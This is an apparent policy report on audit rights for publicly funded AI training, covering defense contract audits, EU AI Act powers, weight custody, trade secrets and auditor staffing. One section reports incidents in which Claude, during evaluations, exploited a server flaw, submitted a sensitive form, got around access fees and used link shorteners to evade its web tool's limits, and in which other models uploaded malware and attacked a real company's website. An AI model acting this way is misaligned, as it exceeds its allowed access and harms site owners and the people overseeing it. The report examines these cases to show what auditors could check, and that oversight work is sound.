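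On July 13, 2026, four months before the certificates were due to become mandatory for many companies, the department suspended the requirement. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials feared it would drive businesses out of defense work, and cites an estimate of more than $7 billion in costs for small companies. The security rules and self-assessments stayed in force, so most contractors still assess themselves nearly seven years after the program began. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the program in October.

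An older program for classified work has been more successful at getting inspectors into companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducted over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 with about 470 staff and $160 million, and documented over 800 security violations, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). That is roughly $35,000 per review, though the money also pays for other work. The companies have a strong reason to cooperate, because they can't do classified work without a clearance.

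An AI funder could use the cybersecurity rules almost unchanged to check how a developer stores the weights of a funded model, but these checks would not show how the model behaves. For promises about testing, the funder could copy the practice of marking self-reported results as low confidence until someone else has checked them. It should also make sure that there are enough qualified assessors before it makes their approval a condition of support, which is much easier with a dozen funded developers than with 80,000 contractors.

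### What governments can see without an award

Governments can already examine some frontier models they did not fund, mostly because the developers agree to it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the US government 30 days to examine an advanced model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as power grid operators. A classified test of a model's cyber abilities is to determine whether the order covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

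The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. But the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. The UK institute also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. This access can be extensive. For example, the institute tested Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off.

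Voluntary testing mainly assesses what a model can do, often shortly before release. It rarely extends to GPU logs, decision records or the bank's modified copy, and a company can withdraw from it, so it can't replace an award's audit terms. An agency could still avoid repeating work by asking the developer for permission to see CAISI's results.

The US government has also gone beyond requests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. But the power to stop a release is different from a right to see how a developer made its decisions, and using that power may make companies more reluctant to provide such access voluntarily.

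Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through the provider's query interface or other technical means, including source code. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

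The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The invented model and Upstage's first tournament model each took about a seventh of that to train. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as having systemic risk on other grounds. Providers of other general-purpose models mostly have to document their work, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

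The Commission's powers are broader than those in the usual audit clause because they cover models whose developers took no public money. But these powers are for enforcing the act. A Commission evaluator has no reason to check whether a Japanese company used subsidized chips for the promised project, and a Korean ministry can't order the Commission to check whether a team kept a promise to Korea.

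In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies for AI data centers, on the condition that the companies met security standards and had the models they developed there evaluated for national security risks. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 as part of a new order meant to speed up data center permits. The government had planned to have the first sites in operation by the end of 2027, so the conditions never applied to a working data center. An agency that wants a safety condition to last should put it in a signed lease or award, because a president can withdraw an instruction to agencies at any time, while the terms of an agreement normally bind both sides until they agree to change them.

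### What the logs of Claude's actions could have shown

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic grouped the cases into four categories and judged that they had minimal effect on the real world. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

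No award gave a public auditor the right to investigate these cases. If the model had been publicly funded and the award had covered test logs as well as training logs, an auditor could have requested specific records for each category.

| What Claude did | Records to request | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The full transcript, with each command and the server's reply | Whether Claude noticed that the server belonged to someone else, and what it changed |
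| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The submitted text, the time and the task instructions | Whether the task invited the action, and who had to deal with the form |
| Got around a token or fee that restricted access to data | The site's refusals, later attempts and the data retrieved | How often Claude tried again after a refusal, and whether the company kept the data |
| Used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web tool | The tool's settings and every address it opened | How many other runs contain the same trick |

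The auditor should also ask for the total number of runs, because five improper forms would point to a habit in 50 runs but might be rare errors in 50 million. For each case, the auditor should find out when Claude acted, when an employee or a monitor first noticed, and when the company told the site's owner. A long gap between the first two dates suggests weak monitoring. If the delay came after the discovery, the auditor should look at how the company handles incidents.

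Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts after more serious incidents earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. As with users' conversations, even an accurate automated search of that many transcripts produces many false alarms for people to read, so an auditor could start with narrower searches of the logs, such as for every form sent to a government web address. Anthropic could find only what it searched for, so the auditor should also see the search terms and be able to run others.

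The earlier incidents also show why transcripts alone can mislead. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. An auditor would have needed both the transcripts and the configuration files to avoid blaming only the model or only the error. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, so the auditor would also have needed the partner's records and a flow-down clause to get them.

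Anthropic later gave much of this access to METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, under an agreement for an independent investigation of the earlier incidents. Anthropic promised to provide transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. A public funder could use these terms as a model for audits after an incident, but a developer that dislikes the direction of an investigation should not be able to end it by declining an extension.

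In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organizations whose websites Claude had used, partly because those organizations had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't check Anthropic's judgment that the effects were minimal. An auditor who was given the names and bound to confidentiality could ask the organizations about the effects.

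## Disputes over secrets, refusals and political misuse

A developer can have good reasons to refuse an auditor access to its files. A leak could destroy a lead that took years to build, the auditor may ask for more than the award allows, and the government behind the audit may want to punish the company. But a developer with something to hide would make the same arguments, so an award needs terms that work whether or not the developer's reasons are genuine.

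### Trade secrets and security details

The size of a developer's model weights makes them harder to leak, but anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The data recipe (which sources the developer used, in what proportions, and how it filtered them) is easier to leak because it may fit on a few pages, and an auditor who has read it would still remember it after taking a job with a competitor. A thief could use a description of how the company protects its weights to decide where to attack.

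Brundage and colleagues agree that many of these details are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Secrecy is therefore a better argument for controlling an auditor's access than for refusing it, although each form of control makes the audit harder.

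In the United States, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, which makes auditors careful about whom they consult. DCAA (2024) tells its staff not to give confidential data to the private firms that help contracting offices, and to confirm that the people they discuss it with are government employees. These rules would be a real obstacle for an auditor who needed an outside AI specialist to interpret a training log. The penalty also comes too late to protect the company. After an accidental leak, DCAA tells the company who received the information and checks that the recipient destroyed it. This may be enough if the leak was a misdirected spreadsheet, but it would not protect model weights that someone had already copied.

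If an auditor leaves a grant recipient's files with the recipient, they generally stay outside the Freedom of Information Act, under eCFR's *Restrictions on public access to records*. But the auditor then has to rely on the developer to produce the evidence again if someone disputes the finding. Exemptions for files an agency holds can depend on paperwork. Under the Department of Energy's (2025) rules for other transactions, a company gets five years of protection for a confidential business plan only if it marks the plan as confidential when submitting it.

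DCAA already prefers to examine original records at the company. Its auditors may copy selected records to support their findings, but not just so they can work from home. For an AI audit, the developer could set up a reading room with the training records on a computer that has no internet connection. The auditor could use only the software on that computer. The developer might also be able to see which files the auditor opened and guess what the auditor suspected. A funding award could let auditors bring their own tools and forbid the developer from monitoring their searches.

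Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive information, on-site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditor's supervisor might then have to approve a finding without seeing the evidence. GAO found poor supervision, among other failures, at DCAA in 2009, so at least one reviewer should have the same access as the auditor. DCAA does not sign nondisclosure agreements, but it will confirm in writing that the law protects the company's data. That is enough for officials, but criminal law may not forbid a private auditor from disclosing the data, so a private auditor should sign a confidentiality agreement.

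Legal privilege can keep a record from the auditor altogether. It protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice, and judges rarely order their release. A related rule protects material that lawyers, or people they supervise, prepare for a lawsuit. Companies have a fair reason to insist on these protections, because showing a privileged memo to an auditor may mean having to show it to opponents in court. But a developer could also send every safety review through its lawyers and then claim they are all privileged.

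DCAA asks the company to explain a claim of privilege in writing and to offer other evidence. If the company still refuses, a senior executive must assert the privilege in writing. Even if the claim is valid, the company must use other records to show that it kept to the contract. An AI award could include the same rule. Lawyers' advice about whether to release a model would remain private, but the developer would still have to show the test scores and who approved the release.

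### An audit copy of the weights

If the agency had its own copy of the weights, the auditor could test the model without the developer's permission, and the developer could not delete that copy or substitute another version. This would be most useful years after training, when the agency has little left to bargain with.

However, the copy would give thieves a second target. Suppose the yearly chance of a theft is 1% at the developer's storage and 3% at the agency's. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or about 4%, four times the risk without the copy. A theft could also do more harm if the agency held a version without safeguards, which auditors need to measure dangerous abilities.

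If the developer has already published the weights, as the Korean project requires, an audit copy adds almost no risk. For a closed model, the developer should normally keep the weights file, give the agency its hash and let the auditor run tests on the developer's premises. If the agency expects the developer to refuse a later test, it could have an independent custodian store an encrypted copy. The agency, the developer and a court appointee could each hold one of three parts of the key, with any two parts enough to open the file. The developer could then not block a test alone, and a thief would need the file and two parts of the key. Each test still requires decrypting the weights, so it should run on an isolated machine.

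### What happens when a company refuses

Suppose the company in the invented defense audit refuses to show the usage logs for its $4.2 million of chip rental. If informal requests fail, the DCAA auditor takes the problem to company officials with the authority to decide. DCAA then sends a formal letter requesting the records and, if necessary, another stating that the company has denied access. DCAA also escalates the dispute through its own management.

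DCAA can also put financial pressure on the company. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it suspends the costs affected by the refusal, which here could be the whole $4.2 million. The *Auditor determination procedure* in the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules (DFARS) requires the auditor to issue a formal notice of suspended or disapproved costs if the two sides can't agree. If the refusal makes any audit impractical, DCAA may consider suspending payments on all affected contracts.

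The next step is a subpoena, a legal order to produce the records. Under section 3841 of title 10 of the United States Code, only DCAA's director can issue one, and the director can't delegate this power. If the company disobeys, a federal district court can order it to comply.

The subpoena covers only records that the department already has the right to examine under the cost and pricing provisions, so it would seldom reach a safety review. Because it is limited to records, DCAA can't use it to make an engineer answer questions or to run the model. The Defense Department's inspector general has a separate subpoena power, and the office's guide (DoD IG, 2023) covers its use in audits as well as investigations.

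Some of these steps lose their force once the developer has used up the computing time.

| Step | Does it still work after the computing time is spent? |
|---|---|
| Informal and written requests | Yes, but the developer has less to lose by refusing |
| Escalation to senior officials | Yes, especially if the developer wants another award |
| Suspended payments | Only if the state still owes the developer money |
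| DCAA subpoena | Only for contracts the statute covers, and only until three years after final payment |
| Court order to obey the subpoena | Yes, if the records still exist |

The subpoena statute covers defense contracts, not grants or free computing time. A ministry that gives a developer computing time therefore needs an equivalent power in its own law, or a contract term that a court can enforce. A developer that refuses access may also have to repay the support, lose future awards, or be liable for fraud if it lied about how it used the support.

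Auditors also have to use the powers they have. Time quotes a 2009 GAO report that found "numerous instances where requests for contractor records were not met" and no evidence in those cases that DCAA supervisors had escalated the problem. DCAA asked for stronger subpoena powers that year, but the Pentagon did not act on the proposal. Some people inside the agency questioned how hard it had tried to use its existing powers.

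Sometimes a company can find out where an auditor's rights end only by refusing a request. The shipyard that kept its internal audits from DCAA won in court, and if it had been punished for refusing, it might have given up rights the law protected. The auditor can reply that the company holds all the evidence and gains from every month of delay. An AI award could protect both sides by letting the developer challenge a request if it preserves the disputed files and immediately gives a sealed copy to a neutral custodian. If the agency lost, the custodian would return the copy unopened.

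An AI award should treat the unexplained loss of a required record as a breach in itself. If a contractor says it has lost or destroyed records, DCAA asks for a detailed written explanation from a senior executive, tells the contracting officer how much it can still audit, and stops treating the matter as a denial of access. It may still question the costs or qualify its opinion. A developer that deleted its logs could thus avoid a subpoena it would have faced for withholding them.

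### The review of Harvard's patents

An audit can hurt a company even if the auditor finds nothing wrong, because it takes up staff time, exposes business plans and worries investors. A government could therefore use its audit rights to punish a recipient for something unrelated to the award.

In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a review of Harvard University's federally funded research and patents. The university had already rejected the Trump administration's demands that it change how it handled campus protests, academics and admissions. In a letter quoted in IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025), Lutnick told Harvard that it was "in breach" of its obligations and that the department was beginning an "immediate comprehensive review" of its compliance.

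The law firm WSGR explains that the letter cited three of Harvard's duties under the Bayh-Dole Act, the law on federally funded inventions: disclosing inventions on time, giving preference to US manufacturing, and bringing inventions into practical use. Harvard had 28 days to list every patent that came from federal research grants and prove that it had complied. The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration* reports that the department also threatened to take ownership of the patents or license them to others.

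The government had a legitimate interest in the answers. Harvard had accepted these duties along with the money, and its dispute with the president did not exempt it from them. GAO has also found weaknesses in how recipients report their inventions. But in its letter, the department accused Harvard of a breach before the review had begun and identified no specific patent that broke the rules. The Bayh-Dole Coalition said that such oversight must be "applied evenly", and the department had chosen a university that was already in a political fight with the administration.

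Lutnick's later comments cast more doubt on the purpose of the review. In September 2025, he said that the government should receive half the profits from university patents based on federally funded research, beginning with a few universities. Zhang and McKenzie (2025) note that this would seemingly violate the Bayh-Dole Act. A recipient could reasonably suspect that the government wanted the records as leverage in negotiating over money.

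### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about contract powers rather than audits. According to the court's account, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from defense systems within 180 days.

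The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might restrict a lawful military operation. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered authorized.

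Anthropic argues that the government punished it for refusing a contract term. In August, a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different rule, was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

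A good audit right might have given the Pentagon a milder option than exclusion. An auditor could have checked that the delivered version of Claude did what the contract required and that nobody had changed it since. But the audit would not have shown what Anthropic might do to a later version, and the two sides would still have disagreed about which uses to allow.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to fear audits. If an auditor reads a staff memo about which military uses the company should refuse, the government could cite that memo as evidence that the company is unreliable. Staff who expect this may stop writing such memos, which would leave less evidence for an honest safety audit.

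### Safeguards against misuse

A stated scope is the simplest safeguard. The award should list the promises that an audit can examine, and each request should name the promise it concerns. The agency should use the files only to check compliance with the award, with an exception for evidence of a crime or an immediate danger. But a scope clause would not have helped Harvard much, since it did have duties under Bayh-Dole and the department asked for records related to them. Harvard's complaint would have been that it was singled out. An agency with a dozen AI awards could avoid this by auditing every recipient on the same schedule. If it has too many for that, it could publish its criteria for selecting some recipients and choose the rest at random.

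The agency should also give notice before it imposes a penalty. Notice protects a recipient from a rushed penalty without exempting it from legitimate requests. In November 2026, a federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's lawsuit seeking Harvard's admissions records because the government had not shown that it had first taken the required steps. *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the agency had to tell Harvard how it had failed to comply and determine that it could not secure compliance voluntarily. The judge did not decide whether Harvard must hand over the data, and *Federal Judge Dismisses Admissions Lawsuit Against Harvard* (Chiasson and Spenner, 2026) notes that the government can sue again.

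Anthropic makes a similar complaint. It received notice by email the day after the formal determination, and argues that Congress required notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon cited urgent national security grounds, which the court accepted. An award should therefore define an emergency narrowly and give the developer a hearing soon after any emergency step. Routine inspections can still happen at short notice, because a dishonest developer could use a long warning to delete files.

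An independent auditor makes it harder for the company or the government to control the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. These rules mainly protect the auditor from the company. A public auditor also needs protection from ministers, such as a fixed term of office and a budget that the funding ministry does not control.

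A company should be able to challenge an auditor who seems biased. DCAA investigates such complaints and temporarily removes the auditor from the affected audits if there is enough reason for an inquiry. Disagreements about access to records do not count as bias, so a company cannot remove an auditor by objecting to a request.

A court or another body outside the funding agency should be able to review disputes. The Energy Department's rules for other transactions let a company appeal a finding that it broke the terms, a termination, a disallowed cost or an overhead rate, but they don't list disputes over access to records. Appeals also go to the department's own senior procurement official, whose office had to agree to the award. A company could still try the courts, but an AI award should say which court or arbitrator can decide whether a request is within scope.

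Court review can be slow and uncertain. The 180 days for removing Claude would have run out in early September, about three weeks before the Washington court ruled. In October 2026, the parties to Harvard's dispute over a freeze of more than $2 billion in grants were still arguing about which court should hear the case, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*. A small developer could run out of money before it won, so temporary orders that stop a penalty during the case may matter more to it than the final ruling.

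None of these safeguards can stop a government from using its other powers. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under a procurement security law, which an audit clause could not have overridden.

### Do audit terms drive companies away?

A developer that can raise private money may decide a public award isn't worth the paperwork and the risk to its secrets. The state could end up funding weaker companies while the strongest ones train without public oversight. This objection is serious because the state needs a frontier developer much more than the developer needs a modest amount of computing time.

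Some evidence supports the concern that audits deter companies from government work. In 2017, GAO interviewed 12 companies about what deterred them from defense work, and they cited slow and complex purchasing, unstable budgets, government-specific contract terms, and worries about intellectual property. Twelve companies are too few to establish how common these complaints are, and their answers do not isolate the effect of audits.

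Congress has limited these powers for some smaller contracts. Under a note in the United States Code, the Defense Contract Audit Agency's subpoena power and some of the rules on access to pricing records do not apply to certain contracts worth less than $7.5 million with small businesses or companies new to defense work. The exemption saves a start-up some trouble but removes the strongest remedy if the start-up refuses an audit.

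The Department of Energy gave similar reasons when it revised its rules for other transactions in 2025. It wanted to reduce the barriers that keep commercial companies out of its research programs and to negotiate terms more familiar to them. Companies without cost-based federal awards can normally keep their existing accounting systems if those systems control and document the project's money. The department can also pay for completed milestones instead of reimbursing expenses. But it kept its right of timely access to relevant records and staff, so it evidently did not think it had to give up access to attract companies.

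Other terms in the same rules could deter companies more than audits do. Companies share the project's costs and can't earn a profit on the research itself, so an AI developer that turned down such an agreement might be doing so for financial reasons rather than to avoid an audit.

In South Korea, inspection did not deter Motif Technologies, which competed for a place after the ministry's experts had read the first-round teams' training logs. But the Korean companies had more to gain from public chips than the largest US developers would.

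Unpredictable penalties may do more damage than audits. The technology industry association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Anthropic ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A company can estimate the cost of keeping job logs and receiving an auditor for two weeks, but not the cost of a penalty that could end all its government business.

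An agency that wants to attract strong developers should simplify its accounting requirements before it weakens auditors' access. It could pay by milestone, accept the developer's ordinary records and publish a list of the files an auditor will request. If a developer still refuses any check on how it uses the public computing time, the agency should give the award to someone else.

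## Whether public agencies have the staff and skill

An audit of publicly funded training needs four kinds of specialist. Accountants check what the developer spent. Machine learning engineers read the job logs, compare weights and test the model. Security specialists examine how the developer stores the weights and who can access them. Lawyers work out what the award lets the auditor see. Few public bodies employ all four, and machine learning engineers are the hardest to hire.

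### Where the specialists work now

DCAA, the US defense audit agency, has far more accountants than AI audits could use. According to its *Management Discussion and Analysis*, a quarter of its employees have a professional certification, such as certified public accountant or certified information systems auditor. Certified information systems auditors know how to test whether a computer log is complete, which would help with job logs. The document mentions no machine learning engineers.

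The inspectors general of the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation know their agencies' awards well and employ auditors, investigators and lawyers. They mostly handle financial audits and fraud cases, so they would have to borrow engineers to examine a model. GAO's science and technology team, formed in 2019, includes engineers and mainly writes assessments for Congress. GAO could review another agency's technical audit, but it is unlikely to spend months on a single start-up.

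CAISI, which tests frontier models, is the obvious place to look for engineers in the US government, but it is very small. Congress gave its parent agency $1.85 billion for the last fiscal year, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's actual budget at about $15 million, which includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people and leave nothing for computing.

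Almost everyone who has commented on CAISI's budget thinks it is too low. IFP estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, says CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The president's 2027 budget requests $27 million, about what IFP thinks a minimal version of the center would cost. A House committee advanced Obernolte's bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

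CAISI has problems besides money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency now runs the center as well. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center has also stopped publishing its research. In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to two White House officials, Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that the center had been directed to stop releasing its evaluations. Some work still appears through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks, the first from its partnership with the center.

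Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the center more attention and money. But it would be a poor arrangement for auditing the Genesis Mission, because the White House leads that program and has an interest in its success.

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to having the skills for an audit of safety practices. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the government has backed the institute with £360 million (about $480 million). The institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.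 The institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model.

However, the institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. Its staff usually work on attacking finished models. Many have probably trained models in earlier jobs, but the institute itself has had little chance to practice checking job logs and checkpoints, which a funding agency would need to do.

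The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. The European Commission set it up in 2024 and planned to employ more than 140 people there, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. The staff also work on research policy and help companies adopt AI, so only some of them would be available to examine a model.

| Body | Size | Specialists it has | What it lacks for an AI audit |
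|---|---|---|---|
| DCAA | $707.9 million and 3,778 authorized positions in fiscal 2025 | Accountants, information systems auditors | Machine learning engineers |
| CAISI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | Model testers | Accountants, a permanent leader, money |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year | Model testers, security specialists | Accountants, experience with training records |
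| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 | Lawyers, technology specialists | A role in checking the terms of awards |
| GAO's technology team | Part of a much larger audit office | Engineers, with accountants and lawyers elsewhere in GAO | Time for individual developers |
| Inspectors general of the Energy Department and NSF | Separate offices in each agency | Auditors, investigators, lawyers | Machine learning engineers |

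### Public and private pay

The UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington was almost the same in 2025, at $195,200. Agencies can pay some senior researchers more, but America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the federal ceiling at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what companies offer even to median AI talent.

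The Star reports that many of the UK institute's employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Someone who gives up $2 million a year for $195,000 takes a pay cut of about 90%. People accept such cuts because they find the work important or want to see government from the inside, but some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Short stays do little harm if the job is to test a new model for a few weeks, but they are a bigger problem if an award gives the state access for ten years, because the engineer who understood the developer's logs may have left by the time someone questions those logs.

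Conflicts of interest can make public service even more costly. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. A public auditor of AI developers should not own shares in them, but this rule excludes or penalizes many of the people who know the industry best.

### Cuts to the US civilian workforce

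The US government reduced its staff sharply in 2025. The Defense Department approved about 53,200 applications for deferred resignation, which let employees stop work and keep their pay until they left. Because of a hiring freeze, it also hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). By January 1, 2026, the department had about 78,000 fewer civilian employees than a year earlier, a drop of 9.9%, according to Inside Government Contracts. GAO reports that 22 major agencies together lost nearly 256,000 people, more than 11% of their staff.

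DCAA obtained exemptions from the freeze for contract auditors, an information technology specialist and a budget analyst, among others. It warned that with fewer auditors, the department could face more noncompliance and larger financial losses. The agency had already shrunk from 4,148 auditors in fiscal 2018 to 3,504 in fiscal 2023, partly because of budget cuts.

It is hard to tell how much the 2025 cuts damaged auditing. The law requires the department to study seven effects, including those on workload and readiness, before it plans a reduction. GAO asked 14 parts of the department about the reductions they had planned for 2023 to 2025, and only one could provide documents covering all seven. DCAA kept up with its legal deadlines in fiscal 2025 despite losing staff, and cut the hours it spends on incurred cost audits by 25%, mainly by removing steps it considered unnecessary. An outside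 reviewer would have to check that judgment.

For AI awards, the loss of accountants matters less than the hiring freeze and its effect on engineers' willingness to join. A few AI audits would need only a handful of DCAA's remaining auditors. But a machine learning engineer considering a 90% pay cut may not take it to join an employer that has just pushed out tens of thousands of people.

### A staffing estimate

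The invented developer with 2.21 million public GPU-hours can be used to estimate how many people an audit would take. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- A GPU-hour is worth $2, so the award is worth $4.42 million.
- The agency carries out one full audit after training ends.
- The developer kept the records the award required and cooperates.
- The safety part covers only the funded model. The auditors repeat a sample of the developer's cyberattack tests and trace how it decided on each release.
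- One person works 46 weeks a year.
- Travel and the auditors' own computing are extra.

The table gives the work in person-weeks. The numbers are guesses, and those for the engineers are the least certain.

| Part of the audit | Accountants | Machine learning engineers | Security specialists | Lawyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and access | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Training record: hours, spending, weights, data | 12 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
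| Deployments | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Downstream uses | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Safety practices | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Report and the developer's reply | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 32 | 8 | 10 | 70 |

Seventy person-weeks are about 1.5 person-years. DCAA's funding is about $187,000 per authorized position, and at that rate the audit would cost about $285,000, or 6% of the award. This estimate is probably too low because DCAA employs few people with expensive technical skills. If the engineers and security specialists cost $350,000 a year each, as in IFP's estimate, the audit would cost about $427,000.

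Market pay changes the result much more if the agency has to pay each machine learning engineer $2 million a year, at the low end of the multimillion-dollar packages The Star mentions.

| Who does the work | Cost of one audit | Share of the $4.42 million award | Cost of ten audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at DCAA's average | $285,000 | 6% | $2.9 million |
| Engineers and security specialists at $350,000 a year | $427,000 | 10% | $4.3 million |
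| As above, but machine learning engineers at $2 million a year | $1.57 million | 36% | $15.7 million |

An audit at market pay would be hard to justify for an award of this size but could be reasonable for a larger one. Each Korean team receives computing worth about $30 million in a round, so even a $1.57 million audit would cost only about 5% of the support, although auditing a larger training run might take longer. For a small award of 100,000 GPU-hours, the audit would cost more than twice as much as the award. An agency with many small awards should check the logs of all of them and fully audit a few, some chosen at random.

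Ten audits a year would require about seven machine learning engineers, four or five accountants, two lawyers and two security specialists. At the $350,000 rate for engineers, the total is $4.3 million, which a ministry that gives away $44 million in computing time could set aside without much difficulty. Hiring the engineers would be harder. Even a US agency with the $15.7 million needed to pay them $2 million each could not offer that salary, because federal pay is capped far below it. The agency would have to find seven people willing to work for much less than they could earn elsewhere, or pay a private company to supply them.

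Seven engineers is not many, and the UK institute has hired far more. But seven would be enough only if the audits were spread evenly over the year. If all ten developers finished at the same time and the ministry wanted the results within eight weeks, before it handed out the next round of chips, it would need 40 engineers at once, or 12 for the three teams left in the Korean tournament. The ministry already brings in ten outside experts for each evaluation, but few professors or company researchers can work full-time for two months on someone else's logs. Staggering the deadlines would be a simple way to reduce the peak.

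The staff an audit needs also depends heavily on the developer's cooperation. If missing records and disputes over access doubled the work to 140 person-weeks, the audit would cost about $850,000 at the middle rate, or 19% of the award. Precise record-keeping terms are therefore one of the best ways to reduce staffing needs.

### Private accountants in defense audits

Hiring private auditors would get around the limits on public pay. The US Defense Department has tried this with accounting firms. Congress required it in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, mainly to help clear the Defense Contract Audit Agency's backlog, and the department issued the first orders in March 2019.

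GAO's 2025 review of the program found that private firms completed 485 of the 2,408 incurred cost audits, or 20%, from fiscal 2020 to 2023. DCAA had planned to give them 200 audits a year from 2021, but they never completed more than 136 in a year, partly because DCAA had reduced the number of claims that needed an audit. DCAA officials said the program freed their own auditors for riskier work.

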